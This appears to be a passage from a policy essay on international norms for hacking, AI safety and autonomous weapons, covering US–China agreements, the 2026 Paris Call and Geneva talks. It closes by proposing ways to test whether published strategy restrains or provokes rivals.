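In 2015, after years of public discussion, a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, proposed 11 voluntary norms for hacking. One was that no state should knowingly use hacking to damage another country's critical infrastructure. On 23 December the General Assembly called on all its members to follow the group's advice. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

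The United States and China still appeal to international rules in cyberspace while accusing each other of breaking them. In August 2026 the United States said it had disrupted a Chinese operation against several American government bodies, including the Justice Department and the Federal Reserve. According to the Chinese newspaper *Legal Daily*, China's Foreign Ministry replied that the United States had hacked China's national time service to prepare for large-scale sabotage. The ministry also urged both countries to take the lead in obeying the rules.

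Such complaints show that the norms have some value, because a government would not bother to cite norms it thought nobody cared about. But the norms have not stopped states from preparing to sabotage each other. MAIM could weaken them further, since a state that hacked a foreign data centre to stop an AI project might also damage services the public relied on.

A narrower rule on commercial spying had more effect at first. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal business secrets for its own companies. Chinese intrusions into American companies fell sharply, although the decline had started the year before. American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. The United States had threatened sanctions shortly before Xi agreed, so pressure as well as persuasion helped produce the agreement.

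In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts had warned publicly for years about handing that decision to a machine. The agreement is a success for open discussion, but it was easy to reach because neither government wanted to give up the decision. Nobody can check whether they are keeping to it.

The rules agreed in November 2026 require less. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. As The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The Paris Call contains no rule against fully autonomous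 AI research, and such a rule could not pass its tipping point without the United States and China.

On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The talks show that public campaigning can keep an issue on the agenda when powerful states would prefer to avoid it. But weapons makers did not wait for governments to agree on rules, and AI laboratories are unlikely to wait either.

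Adler's arms controllers may have done better partly because they agreed on more. Although they belonged to several factions, they had enough in common to oppose their rivals together. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes current arguments about AI as polarised. For *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI interviewed senior national security figures, none of whom was confident that anyone knew the best course of action. The paper compares the information AI companies could provide to the technical advice nuclear scientists gave during the Cold War.

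That comparison is reasonable, but AI companies compete to sell the technology they would be advising on, so a Chinese official might trust their advice less than Soviet scientists trusted the Americans they met at Pugwash.

### What would settle the question

If published arguments teach restraint, we would expect officials to use them when no foreigners are listening. If a Chinese adviser secretly urged the leadership to stop short of fully autonomous AI research, citing mutual danger, that would be the same kind of evidence as Sakharov's letter. The evidence would be stronger if the policy changed while AI was still cheap to develop and China was still behind, because neither cost nor parity could explain the change.

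If a publication provoked a rival, the evidence should look different. The rival's military budget might rise soon afterward, and its officials might cite the publication when they asked for the money. Historians would have to check whether those officials had already wanted the money, as Hu had already wanted more warheads. They could also compare reactions to different publications. If plans for strikes led to requests for missiles and plans for resilience did not, the subject of a publication would matter more than the act of publishing.

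Researchers could test this before the archives open. They could run the same crisis exercise many times with former officials from both countries, choosing at random which teams read the other side's escalation ladder beforehand. If published strategy restrains rivals, teams that read the ladder should more often recognise a limited act of sabotage as a warning and not escalate further. If it provokes them, those teams should strike earlier. The results would be suggestive but not conclusive, because players risk nothing in a game.

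Records of the official US-China talks would reveal more than any exercise or newspaper commentary. They could show whether Chinese negotiators cited American strike plans as a reason to refuse inspections, or the danger of sabotage as a reason to accept them.
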